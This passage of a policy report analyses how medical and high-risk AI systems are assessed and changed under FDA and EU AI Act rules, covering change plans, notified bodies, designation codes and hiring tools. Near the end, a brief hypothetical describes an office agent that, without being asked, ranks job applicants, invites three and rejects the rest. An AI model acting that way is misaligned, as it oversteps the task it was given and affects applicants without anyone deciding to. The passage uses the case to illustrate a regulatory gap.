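Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with plans up to April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. That leaves 12 for all other years, fewer than the 15 the other study found for 2024 alone, so the two must have counted differently. This may be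 partly because the FDA's database and the device's own public summary disagreed for 9 of the 34 devices. All three studies still found that most AI devices have no plan.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers remain. One likely barrier is that a company has to know what it will change next, and how to test those changes, before it has sold the first version. Some companies may also have no significant changes in mind and so lose nothing by not having a plan.

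The same researchers found that the public could see a list of changes for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. The radiology review looked for more detail and found that no public summary described continuous performance monitoring or the decline that would trigger retraining. Companies may have given the FDA this information confidentially, since public summaries can leave out trade secrets. But hospitals cannot learn from the summaries when their software will be retrained or how far its performance may decline first.

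### How Europe handles software changes

The Medical Devices Regulation has no equivalent of the American plan. Manufacturers can make some changes freely, must report others, and need their notified body's approval for major ones. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a working document published with its proposal to reform the regulation, acknowledges that no agreed criteria exist for deciding which changes are substantial. A review costs about €17,500 on average for a change to the quality management system and €52,500 for a change to a product's technical file.

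The national authorities' guidance on significant changes treats a changed algorithm as significant, but it offers limited help. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidance covers only products that still rely on certificates from before the medical device regulation. Retraining is also hard to classify under the guidance, because the program's code may stay the same while its internal numbers, and therefore its answers, change. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider determined in advance do not require a new assessment, but the notified body's checks under medical device law still apply.

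Notified bodies are cautious about devices that keep learning in use. In a 2024 questionnaire on AI in medical devices, their association Team-NB said that such devices cannot be certified unless the manufacturer ensures that they operate safely within the scope of the validation in the technical file. A device that adjusts one alarm threshold between two tested values could meet this condition, because the manufacturer can test the whole range before sale. A network that changes millions of parameters after each patient probably could not, because nobody can test every version it might become. The FDA is more open to automatic updates in principle, but its advice to set boundaries leads to much the same requirement.

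### The European proposal

Under the Commission's December 2025 proposal, a manufacturer and its notified body could agree on a change plan in advance. The manufacturer could then make changes within the agreed boundaries without notifying the body or waiting for its approval. Plans could cover new factory equipment, a longer shelf life or certain software changes. For AI, the proposal would give notified bodies a legal basis for approving a schedule of retraining.

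The FDA reviews every American plan for future changes, whereas in Europe many separate assessors, called notified bodies, would review them. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), member states would remain responsible for these bodies. A broad plan spares a manufacturer fees and delays for years, so manufacturers could have a new reason to shop around for a lenient notified body. Common rules on how specific a plan must be, and a duty to compare every version with the original, would make this harder.

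The notified body would also see the results late, because the same proposal would let manufacturers with a good record go two years between routine audits. A company that retrained its software every quarter could release eight versions in that time. If it misapplied its own tests to the first, it might repeat the mistake with the other seven before an auditor noticed. Sending the notified body a short test report with each release would take little work and would not delay the release.

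The European Commission expects change plans to save between €246 million and €709 million a year. It multiplies the number of changes that notified bodies now review, about 55,000 a year if one adds up its figures, by the fee for each review and by the share of the cost that plans would save:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per change to the quality system | €10,000 | €17,500 | €25,000 |
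| Fee per change to a technical file | €25,000 | €52,500 | €80,000 |
| Share of cost saved | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Saving per year | €246 million | €478 million | €709 million |

The range reflects only uncertainty about fees. All three cases assume a 30% saving, which is probably the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from industry and expert estimates, and already allows for the cost of the plans and for changes that would not qualify. If plans saved 10% instead, the middle estimate would fall to about €159 million. Low American uptake is a reason to consider this lower figure, although a plan for replacing factory equipment may be much easier to write than one for retraining a network.

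The Commission believes the real savings would be higher, because its estimate leaves out manufacturers' internal work. But the estimate covers all medical devices and diagnostic tests, so it does not show how much AI companies would save. It also does not count the benefit of notified bodies stopping bad changes, as they do now.

### A device built on a language model

Change plans were developed for software with a narrow task, such as classifying an image. Some newer devices use large language models, which write answers to open questions. An early European example is Prof. Valmed, made by the German company Validated Medical Information. The device was certified in 2025 in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. Its intended purpose is to help health professionals make decisions about diagnosis and treatment. A doctor types a question, the software searches a curated collection of medical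 documents, and a language model writes an answer based on the results.

The certificate shows that a notified body accepted this purpose, but not how often the answers were right in tests. European law requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices. The company therefore does not have to publish the evidence the notified body reviewed, or its arrangements for changing the underlying model.

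A change plan would work well for some parts of a device like this. The maker could add new treatment guidelines to the document collection every month. The plan could name the permitted publishers, require a doctor to check each addition, and require the maker to repeat a fixed set of questions to check that old answers had not become worse. If an answer was wrong, the maker could usually trace it to a document and remove that document.

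Replacing the base model is much harder to plan for. When the maker of the retina software retrains its classifier, the software still receives the same kind of photograph and gives one of two answers, so the company can count both kinds of error, missed disease and false alarms. A new language model may handle thousands of kinds of question differently. It might give better answers about heart disease but overlook a drug interaction that the old model mentioned, and sound equally confident about both. A plan can include a switch to the supplier's next model, but nobody can describe the effects of that change before the model exists.

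The protocol also depends on control that the maker may not have. The FDA wants to know which data went into retraining and how the developer kept the test cases separate from it. A maker that rents its model often can't provide this information, or rule out that the new model was trained on published test questions. The supplier may also withdraw the original model, leaving the maker unable to compare it with later models on new questions. Small losses in performance could then accumulate unnoticed from one model to the next.

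Testing open answers also takes far more work. Grading 3,000 of the new model's answers at ten minutes each would take specialists 500 hours. If they found no dangerous answers, the maker could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers is dangerous, provided the test questions resemble those doctors ask. If doctors asked 10,000 questions a day, the model could still give up to about ten dangerous answers daily.

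The review *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an American plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". A restricted replacement might still qualify. If a language model only sorts radiology reports into five levels of urgency, the maker can test its successor almost as it would test an image classifier. If the maker also runs the model on its own computers, it can decide when to switch and keep the original for comparison. For a device that answers open questions with a rented model, requiring a new assessment of each replacement is safer, although doctors may have to use an older, less accurate model while they wait.

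## Who assesses a biometric system under the AI Act

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, most providers of high-risk AI systems assess their own systems. They therefore have no notified body to assess a new language model, whereas the maker of an AI medical device can ask the one that certified the device. Outside product law, biometric systems are the only ones that may need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid one by following harmonised standards in full. By autumn 2026 the Commission had cited only one AI standard in the Official Journal, and that standard does not cover the systems themselves.

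### The route for a face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells software that compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, because the software recognises people from a distance without their taking part. The AI Act treats it as high-risk, along with software that uses biometric data, such as faces and voices, to infer emotions or sort people into sensitive categories. Software that only confirms a claimed identity, as at a passport gate, is not on the Act's high-risk list.

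The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. If the software wrongly identifies 1 visitor in 1,000 as a banned fan, stewards at a match with 40,000 visitors will stop about 40 innocent people. If ten banned fans also come and the software recognises nine of them, more than four in five alerts will be false. A harmonised standard can set out how to measure such errors, for which groups of people, and perhaps how many are acceptable.

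If the company fully applies harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, it may choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards are missing, or the company applies only part of them, it must use a notified body. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, as it did for excavators, the notified body examines only the restricted part.

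Under internal control, the company checks its quality management system against the Act and examines its technical file. It also confirms that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file. Then it signs the declaration of conformity. Before sale, nobody outside the company checks that it applied the standards in full.

If the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority, normally the country's data protection authority, takes the place of the notified body. The provider can't choose a lenient assessor, but the authority may later have to investigate a system that it approved itself.

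### What the notified body examines

Annex VII of the Act divides the outside assessment into two parts, one for the company and one for the system. The company's application includes a description of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers and the technical file for each (SpringLex, *Annex VII Conformity based on an assessment of the quality management system*). The notified body decides whether the quality management system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as testing, data management and monitoring after sale, and gives its reasons.

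The notified body then examines the technical file, which describes how the company built, trained and tested the software. It gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this, remotely if necessary. It can ask the company for more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For the stadium software, it might film volunteers of different ages and skin colours under floodlights and count how often the software matches them to the wrong person.

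Access to the trained model is harder to obtain. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity, and then make a reasoned request. This restriction protects the company's most valuable asset. It probably weakens the assessment of face recognition only slightly, because an assessor can learn most of what it needs by running the software on many faces. It could weaken the assessment more for a system with rare failures that nobody thinks to test for.

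If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which for biometric systems is valid for up to four years. If it fails, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data were the problem, the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

These powers go further than the record checks that PIP's auditors relied on. But the notified body has to run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the company's, so an easily satisfied body can approve the stadium software without running it.

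### A hiring tool and a medical device

Of the eight high-risk areas on the Act's list, only biometrics can require assessment by a notified body, which is an outside assessor. The stadium company needs one if a standard is missing. In the other seven areas, providers of high-risk systems use internal control whether or not standards exist. This applies to software that ranks job applicants, and to high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts.

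| System | Provider fully applies standards that cover all requirements | Standards missing or only partly applied |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition for a stadium | Internal control or notified body | Notified body |
| Face recognition for the police | Internal control or market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority |
| Hiring tool | Internal control | Internal control |
| AI medical device in class IIa or higher | Notified body | Notified body |

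Legislators relied on self-assessment and limited outside assessment in the Act's first years because certifiers knew product safety but had little experience of risks such as discrimination. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other seven areas. A shortage of assessors is a good reason to begin with few areas, but it does not make a hiring tool less risky than face recognition at a stadium. Rejected applicants rarely learn how the software ranked them, so they are unlikely to notice an error that the provider missed.

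Medical device law sets the assessment procedure for an AI medical device. The notified body that examines the device also checks it against the AI Act's requirements. The same procedure applies even if the device also falls into one of the eight areas, for instance because it recognises patients' emotions.

Some product laws let a notified body examine a product's design without auditing the company behind it, and Jacobs and colleagues point out that the original AI Act did not add such an audit. They consider the audit essential for systems that keep learning or whose workings nobody can interpret, because a single inspection shows little about how such a system will behave later. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added the audit but dropped the Act's own checks of the technical file, so in some cases an assessor could have approved the company without testing the AI. Legislators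 included both the audit and the technical file checks in the final text.

Another gap arises because AI in a product is high-risk only if the product law requires outside assessment, and medical device law exempts most devices made for a single patient from that assessment. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software for diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause death if wrong. It belongs to the highest device class, yet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply to it.

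Makers of some other products, such as toys, can avoid a notified body by following standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they keep this option only if they also apply AI standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements. But under the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, an AI component alone does not oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. These two rules are hard to reconcile while the AI standards are missing, so a cautious toy maker would use a notified body.

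### One standard in the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to deliver the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. Most high-risk requirements were due to apply that month, so companies would have had no time to put the standards into practice. The Council's timeline describes the standards as highly complex and the first of their kind.

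The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader set for all industries. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft covered management responsibility, data, suppliers, incident reports and the control of changes, including changes planned in advance for systems that keep learning. Providers and notified bodies can use the standard as a common reference for the first part of an Annex VII assessment, but it does not set out how to measure false matches at a stadium gate. A biometric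 provider that follows it in full still has no standards for the system itself, so the provider cannot yet choose internal control.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists how far the others had got by 10 July 2026:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Terms and categories | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
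| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | Consultation over, comments under review before another vote |
| Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

After a consultation, the committee works through the comments, the national standards bodies vote, and the Commission decides whether to cite the standard. For EN 18286, these steps took roughly a year from the draft in late 2025. If the standards on bias and data quality take as long, the Commission will cite them around September 2027, less than three months before the rules for biometric systems apply. Both standards are important for face recognition, because software trained mostly on light-skinned faces tends to make more mistakes on other faces.

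If standards do not arrive, the Commission can write common specifications, which have the same effect on the choice of procedure. In July 2026 legislators still counted these among the missing tools. The Commission can probably write them faster than a committee of hundreds of experts can agree on a standard, but it has fewer engineers. Specifications that covered every requirement would let biometric providers return to internal control, so if they were written hastily, providers could end up assessing their own systems against weak tests, with no outside assessor.

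Whoever writes the standards therefore influences how many systems an outsider will examine. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of standards more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request is reasonable, because a lenient test for false matches would affect every provider that relies on the standard, and the people whose faces the cameras scan have little chance to follow the drafting.

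### Postponed dates and missing assessors

Because of these delays, the European Union postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026. For systems in the eight listed areas, including biometrics and hiring, they now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The date for AI in products is 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

Systems already on sale get more time. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its stadium software before December 2027, it can keep selling the same version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Providers whose systems are meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The exemption lets companies keep working products on the market, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline.

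The delay was also supposed to give member states time to designate notified bodies. Team-NB, the association of medical notified bodies, complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. It expected that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, once the necessary European and national rules were in place. If so, few or no bodies held an AI designation at the end of 2026. Team-NB's members have an interest in stressing the shortage because they want a simple route to designation, but legislators also cited late national preparations as a reason for the delay.

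A start in January 2027 would leave 11 months before the date for biometric systems and 19 months before the date for products. The first designation under the Medical Devices Regulation took about 20 months. The comparison is rough, because medical bodies could not apply in the first six months and then faced inspections by joint European teams. Even so, a company that needs a certificate by December 2027 depends on authorities working much faster this time, since the notified body also needs months to do its assessment.

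For products, the amending regulation temporarily allows notified bodies designated under product law to assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law before they have an AI designation, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. Their existing designation must also have included a check against the AI Act's rules on independence and competence, including the requirement for staff who know the relevant types of AI. An authority that designated a lift inspector ten years ago is unlikely to have checked that, so some of these bodies may not qualify.

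It is also unclear when the temporary power ends. The recitals describe it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would lapse about six months before the rules for AI in products apply. The article itself sets only a deadline for applications, so a body that applies in time could keep using the power after the 18 months. A manufacturer planning an assessment for spring 2028 needs to know which reading is right.

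The temporary power does not cover biometrics, so the stadium company, whose rules apply first, needs a notified body with a full AI designation. If it finds none and the standards are still incomplete, it cannot lawfully launch a new system.

The regulation also tries to speed up designation. A body that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can file a single application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for such a procedure. A body designated under several product laws applies only once for AI, and the result counts for all of them. Authorities may also reuse documents from earlier designations. This saves work on requirements such as insurance and independence, which hardly differ between lifts and software. It saves less on expertise, because experience with lift brakes is little evidence that a body can assess neural networks.

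### What a designation code attests

An AI designation covers only certain kinds of systems. The European Union introduced a list of codes in July 2026 to describe them:

| Group | What the codes describe | Number of codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies | 11 | Toys, lifts, medical devices |
| AIB | The biometric use | 3 | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition |
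| AIH | The technology | 8 | Image and video, text, generative AI |

A body assessing the stadium software needs the codes AIB 0201, for remote biometric identification, and presumably AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. For a medical device that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions, it would combine the medical device code with AIH 0301, which covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI", meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence.

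Combining codes is meant to ensure that a notified body is fully competent for whatever it assesses. This is sensible because an expert in medical devices may know little about language models, and vice versa. But a code only defines what a body may assess, and how well the body can do so depends on what the authority checked before granting the code.

Part of that check will usually come from accreditation. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for product certifiers, for Annex VII assessments over a standard for auditors of management systems, because the assessor has to judge the technical file as well as the company. EN ISO/IEC 17065 applies to certifiers of any kind of product. It requires competent staff but does not define what they must know to assess a generative model. The Commission planned guidelines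 on the competences and designation of AI assessors, according to a document on IPEX, the European parliaments' document exchange.

The check is probably most reliable for older technologies. Researchers have measured errors in face recognition for decades, so an authority can ask an applicant to test a known system and compare the result with published figures. AIH 0301 covers a much wider range of behaviour, from generating images to giving medical advice. A body with specialists in one of these areas might get the code and then assess the other, although the product code limits this for medical devices.

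Designation under the code for agentic AI is the weakest evidence of a body's competence. Most agents run on general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether they belong under AIH 0301 or AIH 0401, and a careful body would apply for both. No standard on the July list deals specifically with agents. The code also covers any other emerging technology without its own code, so a body could hold a valid designation for a technology that did not exist when the authority examined its staff. The Commission can add new codes as technology develops, which would narrow this category. Until it does, a provider of an agent should ask a notified body which similar systems it has tested and how.

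### Choosing a lenient assessor for AI

Annex VII lets the stadium company choose which notified body to apply to, and the company pays that body's fees. This creates the same incentives to be lenient that undercover reporters exposed with the fake hip and the mandarin net, although the shortage of AI assessors will weaken them at first. The company must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which prevents it from running two assessments at once and keeping the better result.

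Notified bodies must also tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate or the approval of a quality system. They share positive decisions on request. If one body rejects the stadium software, a second body should therefore learn of the rejection and can ask for the reasons.

These rules are weaker than those for medical devices in one respect. A device maker must disclose earlier withdrawn or refused applications, but Annex VII does not require an AI provider to do so. If the stadium company expects a refusal, it can withdraw and apply elsewhere, and the first body has no refusal to report. Adding the medical device rule to Annex VII would close this gap with almost no added burden.

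Without standards, it is harder to prove that a notified body is too lenient. One body might accept 1 wrong match in 1,000 visitors and another insist on 1 in 100,000, and each could call its limit appropriate. Once the standards are available, the provider can return to internal control instead of using a notified body. A strict body may then lose that customer, which gives it another reason to be lenient.

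The national notifying authority supervises first. When it proposes to designate a body, the Commission and the other member states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited, and two months if it is not. They normally decide from documents, whereas a joint European team also visits notified bodies for medical devices. If doubts about a body arise later, the Commission can investigate. It can suspend or withdraw the designation itself if the member state fails to act, but this power does not help to find problems that are still unknown.

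AI has one advantage over implants here, in that others can repeat the measurement, as with the factory emissions in Gujarat. A second assessor that runs the same version of the stadium software on the same faces should get nearly the same error rates. A public authority could keep a secret set of test images, run a few certified systems on it each year, and see which notified bodies had approved the worst-performing ones. The Act sets up no routine programme of this kind.

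### When the Commission chooses the notified body

Providers of a small group of systems no longer choose their own assessor. Article 75(1e), which the European Union added in July 2026, makes the AI Office responsible for the assessment of these systems before sale. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a designated notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

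Like the Gujarat experiment, Article 75(1e) takes the choice of assessor away from the company under assessment, but the company still pays the assessor directly and the article requires no re-checks. The choice probably matters more than the payment, because a notified body that wants more of this work has to satisfy the Commission and gains little from pleasing the provider if the provider cannot hire it again. Direct payment is still a weakness when the same body certifies the provider's other products, because it may not want to upset a regular customer. The Commission could reduce this risk by avoiding bodies that already work for the provider, but the article does not say how the Commission should choose.

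The new rule will apply to few systems. It covers only high-risk systems that need an outside assessment under Article 43 and belong to one of two groups that the AI Office supervises. The first group consists of systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group as the system. The second consists of systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

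By far the most important of the first group's four exceptions removes AI related to products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, which account for most of the cases where the Act requires a notified body. The exceptions for critical infrastructure and the courts don't affect the need for a notified body, because those systems use internal control anyway. The last exception removes certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide themselves. Few of these would have needed a notified body either, since a market surveillance authority assesses biometric systems for the police.

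That leaves biometric systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a service that infers callers' emotions from their voices, sold by the company that trained the underlying model. If another company built the same service on a rented model, it would choose its own notified body, unless the service was part of a very large platform. The risk to callers would be much the same, so the difference comes from who supervises the provider.

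The second group covers biometric functions on large platforms. A social network that estimates users' ages from video selfies might qualify, if age counts as a protected characteristic for this purpose. This group has no exception for products, so a medical device built into a large platform would also qualify under the article's wording, but such cases will be rare.

Even these providers can avoid the AI Office's assessment once the Commission has cited enough standards, because they may then choose internal control. The rule will probably matter most between December 2027 and the completion of the standards, and perhaps for only a handful of systems. If there are that few, the Commission could easily publish which notified body it chose for each one and have a second body repeat the tests. The rule doesn't cover the stadium company, because its software runs on a model that only compares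 faces, so the company will keep choosing its own assessor.

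## When an updated hiring tool needs a new assessment

A company that sells a hiring tool assesses it without a notified body. When it updates the tool, it also decides for itself whether the update calls for a new assessment. The answer depends on Article 3(23) of the AI Act, which defines a substantial modification. A change is substantial if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It happens after the system went on the market or into use.
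2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system must go through conformity assessment again, whether it is sold again or the same customer keeps using it. The Blue Guide's test leaves this point unclear for software.

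Article 43(4) also has a rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change to such a system or its performance is not substantial if the provider pre-determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. "Pre-determined" is arguably stricter than "foreseen". A vendor can foresee that its tool's rankings will shift as the tool learns, but it has pre-determined the change only if it has also fixed what may shift and how far.

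The word "affects" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. The rule would add little if the word covered only changes that make a system unlawful, because providers may not sell an unlawful system anyway, but almost any retraining would count if it covered every change in accuracy. CERRE suggests an intermediate reading, in which a change counts if it creates new risks or significantly alters the system's performance, bias or robustness. However, the Act gives no figure for "significantly", so two vendors with the same test results could disagree about whether a change counts.

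### Five changes to one tool

In CERRE's main example, a retailer (the deployer) buys a tool from a vendor (the provider) to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs against a set profile.

Suppose the retailer starts using the tool for all its vacancies, with no technical change. The tool's intended purpose is the use described in the vendor's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Ranking accountants is a new purpose if these materials mention only entry-level shop jobs, but not if they mention "recruitment", even if the vendor tested the tool only on shop workers. CERRE finds it unclear how far a purpose can widen within one use on the Act's high-risk list before the change becomes substantial.

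Assessing the wider use also requires evidence that may not exist. If the tool shortlists about 30% of applicants, the vendor needs data on roughly 650 men and 650 women to measure the gap between their shortlisting rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. A large retailer may get that many applications for shop work in a few weeks but may never get that many for its legal department.

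Routine retraining doesn't change the tool's purpose. In CERRE's example, the retailer's HR department periodically retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and results may shift slightly between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this retraining and set limits for each group, retraining that stays within those limits needs no new assessment. Without such a plan, the HR department would have to judge whether the shift affects compliance, probably with less data and expertise than the vendor.

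It is also uncertain whether a tool that staff retrain once a year "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43(4). If it does not, the special rule and its documentation requirement do not apply, and the vendor can rely on having "foreseen or planned" the retraining. Applying the looser wording to a tool that changes less often is defensible, but the vendor would then not have to document how much results may change. In either case, last year's hires partly reflect the tool's own rankings. If it shortlisted few older applicants, it now has few successful older employees to learn from. The Act separately requires providers to reduce such feedback loops.

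A change of scoring weights can alter the results more than retraining does, although the code and the training data stay the same. Suppose the retailer uses the vendor's settings page to give weekend availability half of the total weight instead of a fifth, and takes the difference from experience:

| Applicant | Experience | Skills test | Weekend availability | Old score (weights 50/30/20) | New score (weights 20/30/50) |
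|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who cares for a child at weekends | 90 | 80 | 20 | 73 | 52 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 100 | 71 | 83 |

Both applicants used to make the shortlist with a cut-off of 70. Now A does not, and would not even if the retailer lowered the cut-off to 60. If more women than men care for children at weekends, the shortlist will include fewer women.

The vendor built the settings page, so it foresaw that customers would change the weights, but it may have tested only a few combinations. The first assessment is best read as covering only the combinations the vendor tested. The vendor can enforce this limit by making the page reject all others.

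In CERRE's fourth variant, the vendor replaces the tool's underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The special rule for learning systems fits this case poorly because the tool has not learned anything. The vendor would have to show that it planned the replacement. As with medical software, mentioning the replacement in the file does not establish what its effects will be, so without agreed tests and limits the change is probably substantial.

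The vendor has to test the new model to find out whether it affects compliance, so the vendor does much of the work of a new assessment before knowing whether one is needed. For a hiring tool, the rest is the paperwork of internal control. This is a much smaller burden than the wait for a notified body that a medical device maker faces, so the case for reading the rule narrowly is weaker for hiring tools.

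Vendors often try a new version on a share of real users first. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Real-world tests of high-risk systems need a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, among other safeguards. CERRE notes that such a trial inside an existing service could count as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. A rejection by the new version affects the applicant the same way under either classification.

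The clearest case is the retailer that starts using the tool to judge existing staff for promotion. The Act lists recruitment and promotion as separate high-risk uses, and CERRE assumes that moving from one listed use to another is a substantial modification. In its example, the retailer also gives the tool attendance records and performance reviews, which the vendor never trained it on, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If that feature inferred employees' emotions, a new assessment would not make it legal, because the Act bans most emotion recognition at work.

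### The incentive to plan for everything

In all five cases, the outcome depends on what the vendor wrote in the first assessment. A vendor could describe its product as "a tool for ranking candidates for any position, retrained up to four times a year, on the current model or its successors". Most of the changes above would then look planned.

As CERRE points out, the scope of the first assessment also determines who is responsible for reassessment later. If the scope is narrow, a retailer that uses the tool beyond it may become the tool's provider. A broader scope reduces that risk for the vendor's customers, which is a selling point.

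A broad assessment can also be good for applicants if the vendor has tested the tool for every job and every planned change. The danger is that the assessment describes more jobs or changes than the vendor has tested. In the United States, the FDA reads a medical device's change plan before the device goes on sale, but nobody outside the company has to read a hiring vendor's plan. A market surveillance authority can demand the file later, but may have little reason to unless someone complains.

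The exemption for tools already on sale before December 2027 is even harder to apply. A tool loses it after a significant design change, which the recitals of the original Act treat as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But these tools have no initial assessment to compare the change against. A vendor could say that it had always planned to replace the model, and there may be no earlier document to check that claim against.

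### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a customer takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The retailer that starts using its hiring tool on existing staff has substantially modified the tool, so it must now assess the modified tool itself, keep the technical file and monitor the results.

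CERRE illustrates the third situation with a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant. The company writes a prompt template, sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. It has not changed the assistant itself, but it has built a hiring tool and is now the provider of a high-risk system. Heavy retraining could also make it the provider of a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the threshold for this as one-third of computing power.

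The assistant's supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union specified this duty in July 2026. Where relevant, the supplier must hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

New providers need this help. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied a hiring tool that uses another company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The team included staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, who knew the problem from a customer's side. They found that the provider of such a tool struggles to obtain the technical information it needs to show compliance, both before and after sale. Without that information,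 recruiters are also less able to oversee the tool.

The supplier can avoid the duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The Act does not settle where this statement must appear or whether the supplier must also block such changes technically. The exemption suits a general assistant much better than a hiring tool, which is high-risk from the start. The retailer's vendor therefore probably cannot use it to refuse help when the retailer modifies the tool.

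Ruling out high-risk uses also helps the supplier keep its assistant out of the high-risk category. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant that its supplier presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the supplier consistently excludes high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant sorting CVs.

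A supplier that has excluded high-risk use may still have to cooperate under another paragraph of Article 25. That paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will give it. Since July 2026 it has expressly covered suppliers of AI models, with no exemption for those that prohibit high-risk use. CERRE considers it unclear which paragraph prevails. The paragraph exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so a company that downloads a free and open-source general-purpose model may have to find someone to sign an agreement with.

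The supplier and the customer may both be unaware that responsibility has moved. CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification, and a supplier with many customers cannot monitor what each one builds. A customer that does not realise it has become a provider will not ask for the documentation.

### Hiring that nobody assigned

A tool's purpose can also change through habit. CERRE describes a company that gives every employee a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Under the Act, a provider can treat a system as not high-risk if it performs only a preparatory task and does not profile people. Summarising one CV looks preparatory, but a table comparing ten candidates is close to a ranking.

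An agent may rank job applicants even if nobody has decided to use it for that or made a habit of it. Suppose a shop manager tells an agent to fill the gaps in the Saturday team. The agent finds a folder of old applications, picks the best three, invites them to interviews and tells the others that the job has gone. The manager never asked it to rank anyone, so nobody made the decision that Article 25 presupposes.

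According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft covers interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An agent's provider would then be responsible if hiring was a feasible and foreseeable use that the provider had not consistently excluded. This is better for rejected applicants than having nobody responsible. But almost any capable office agent can sort applications, so its provider would have to either assess it for hiring or credibly exclude that use.

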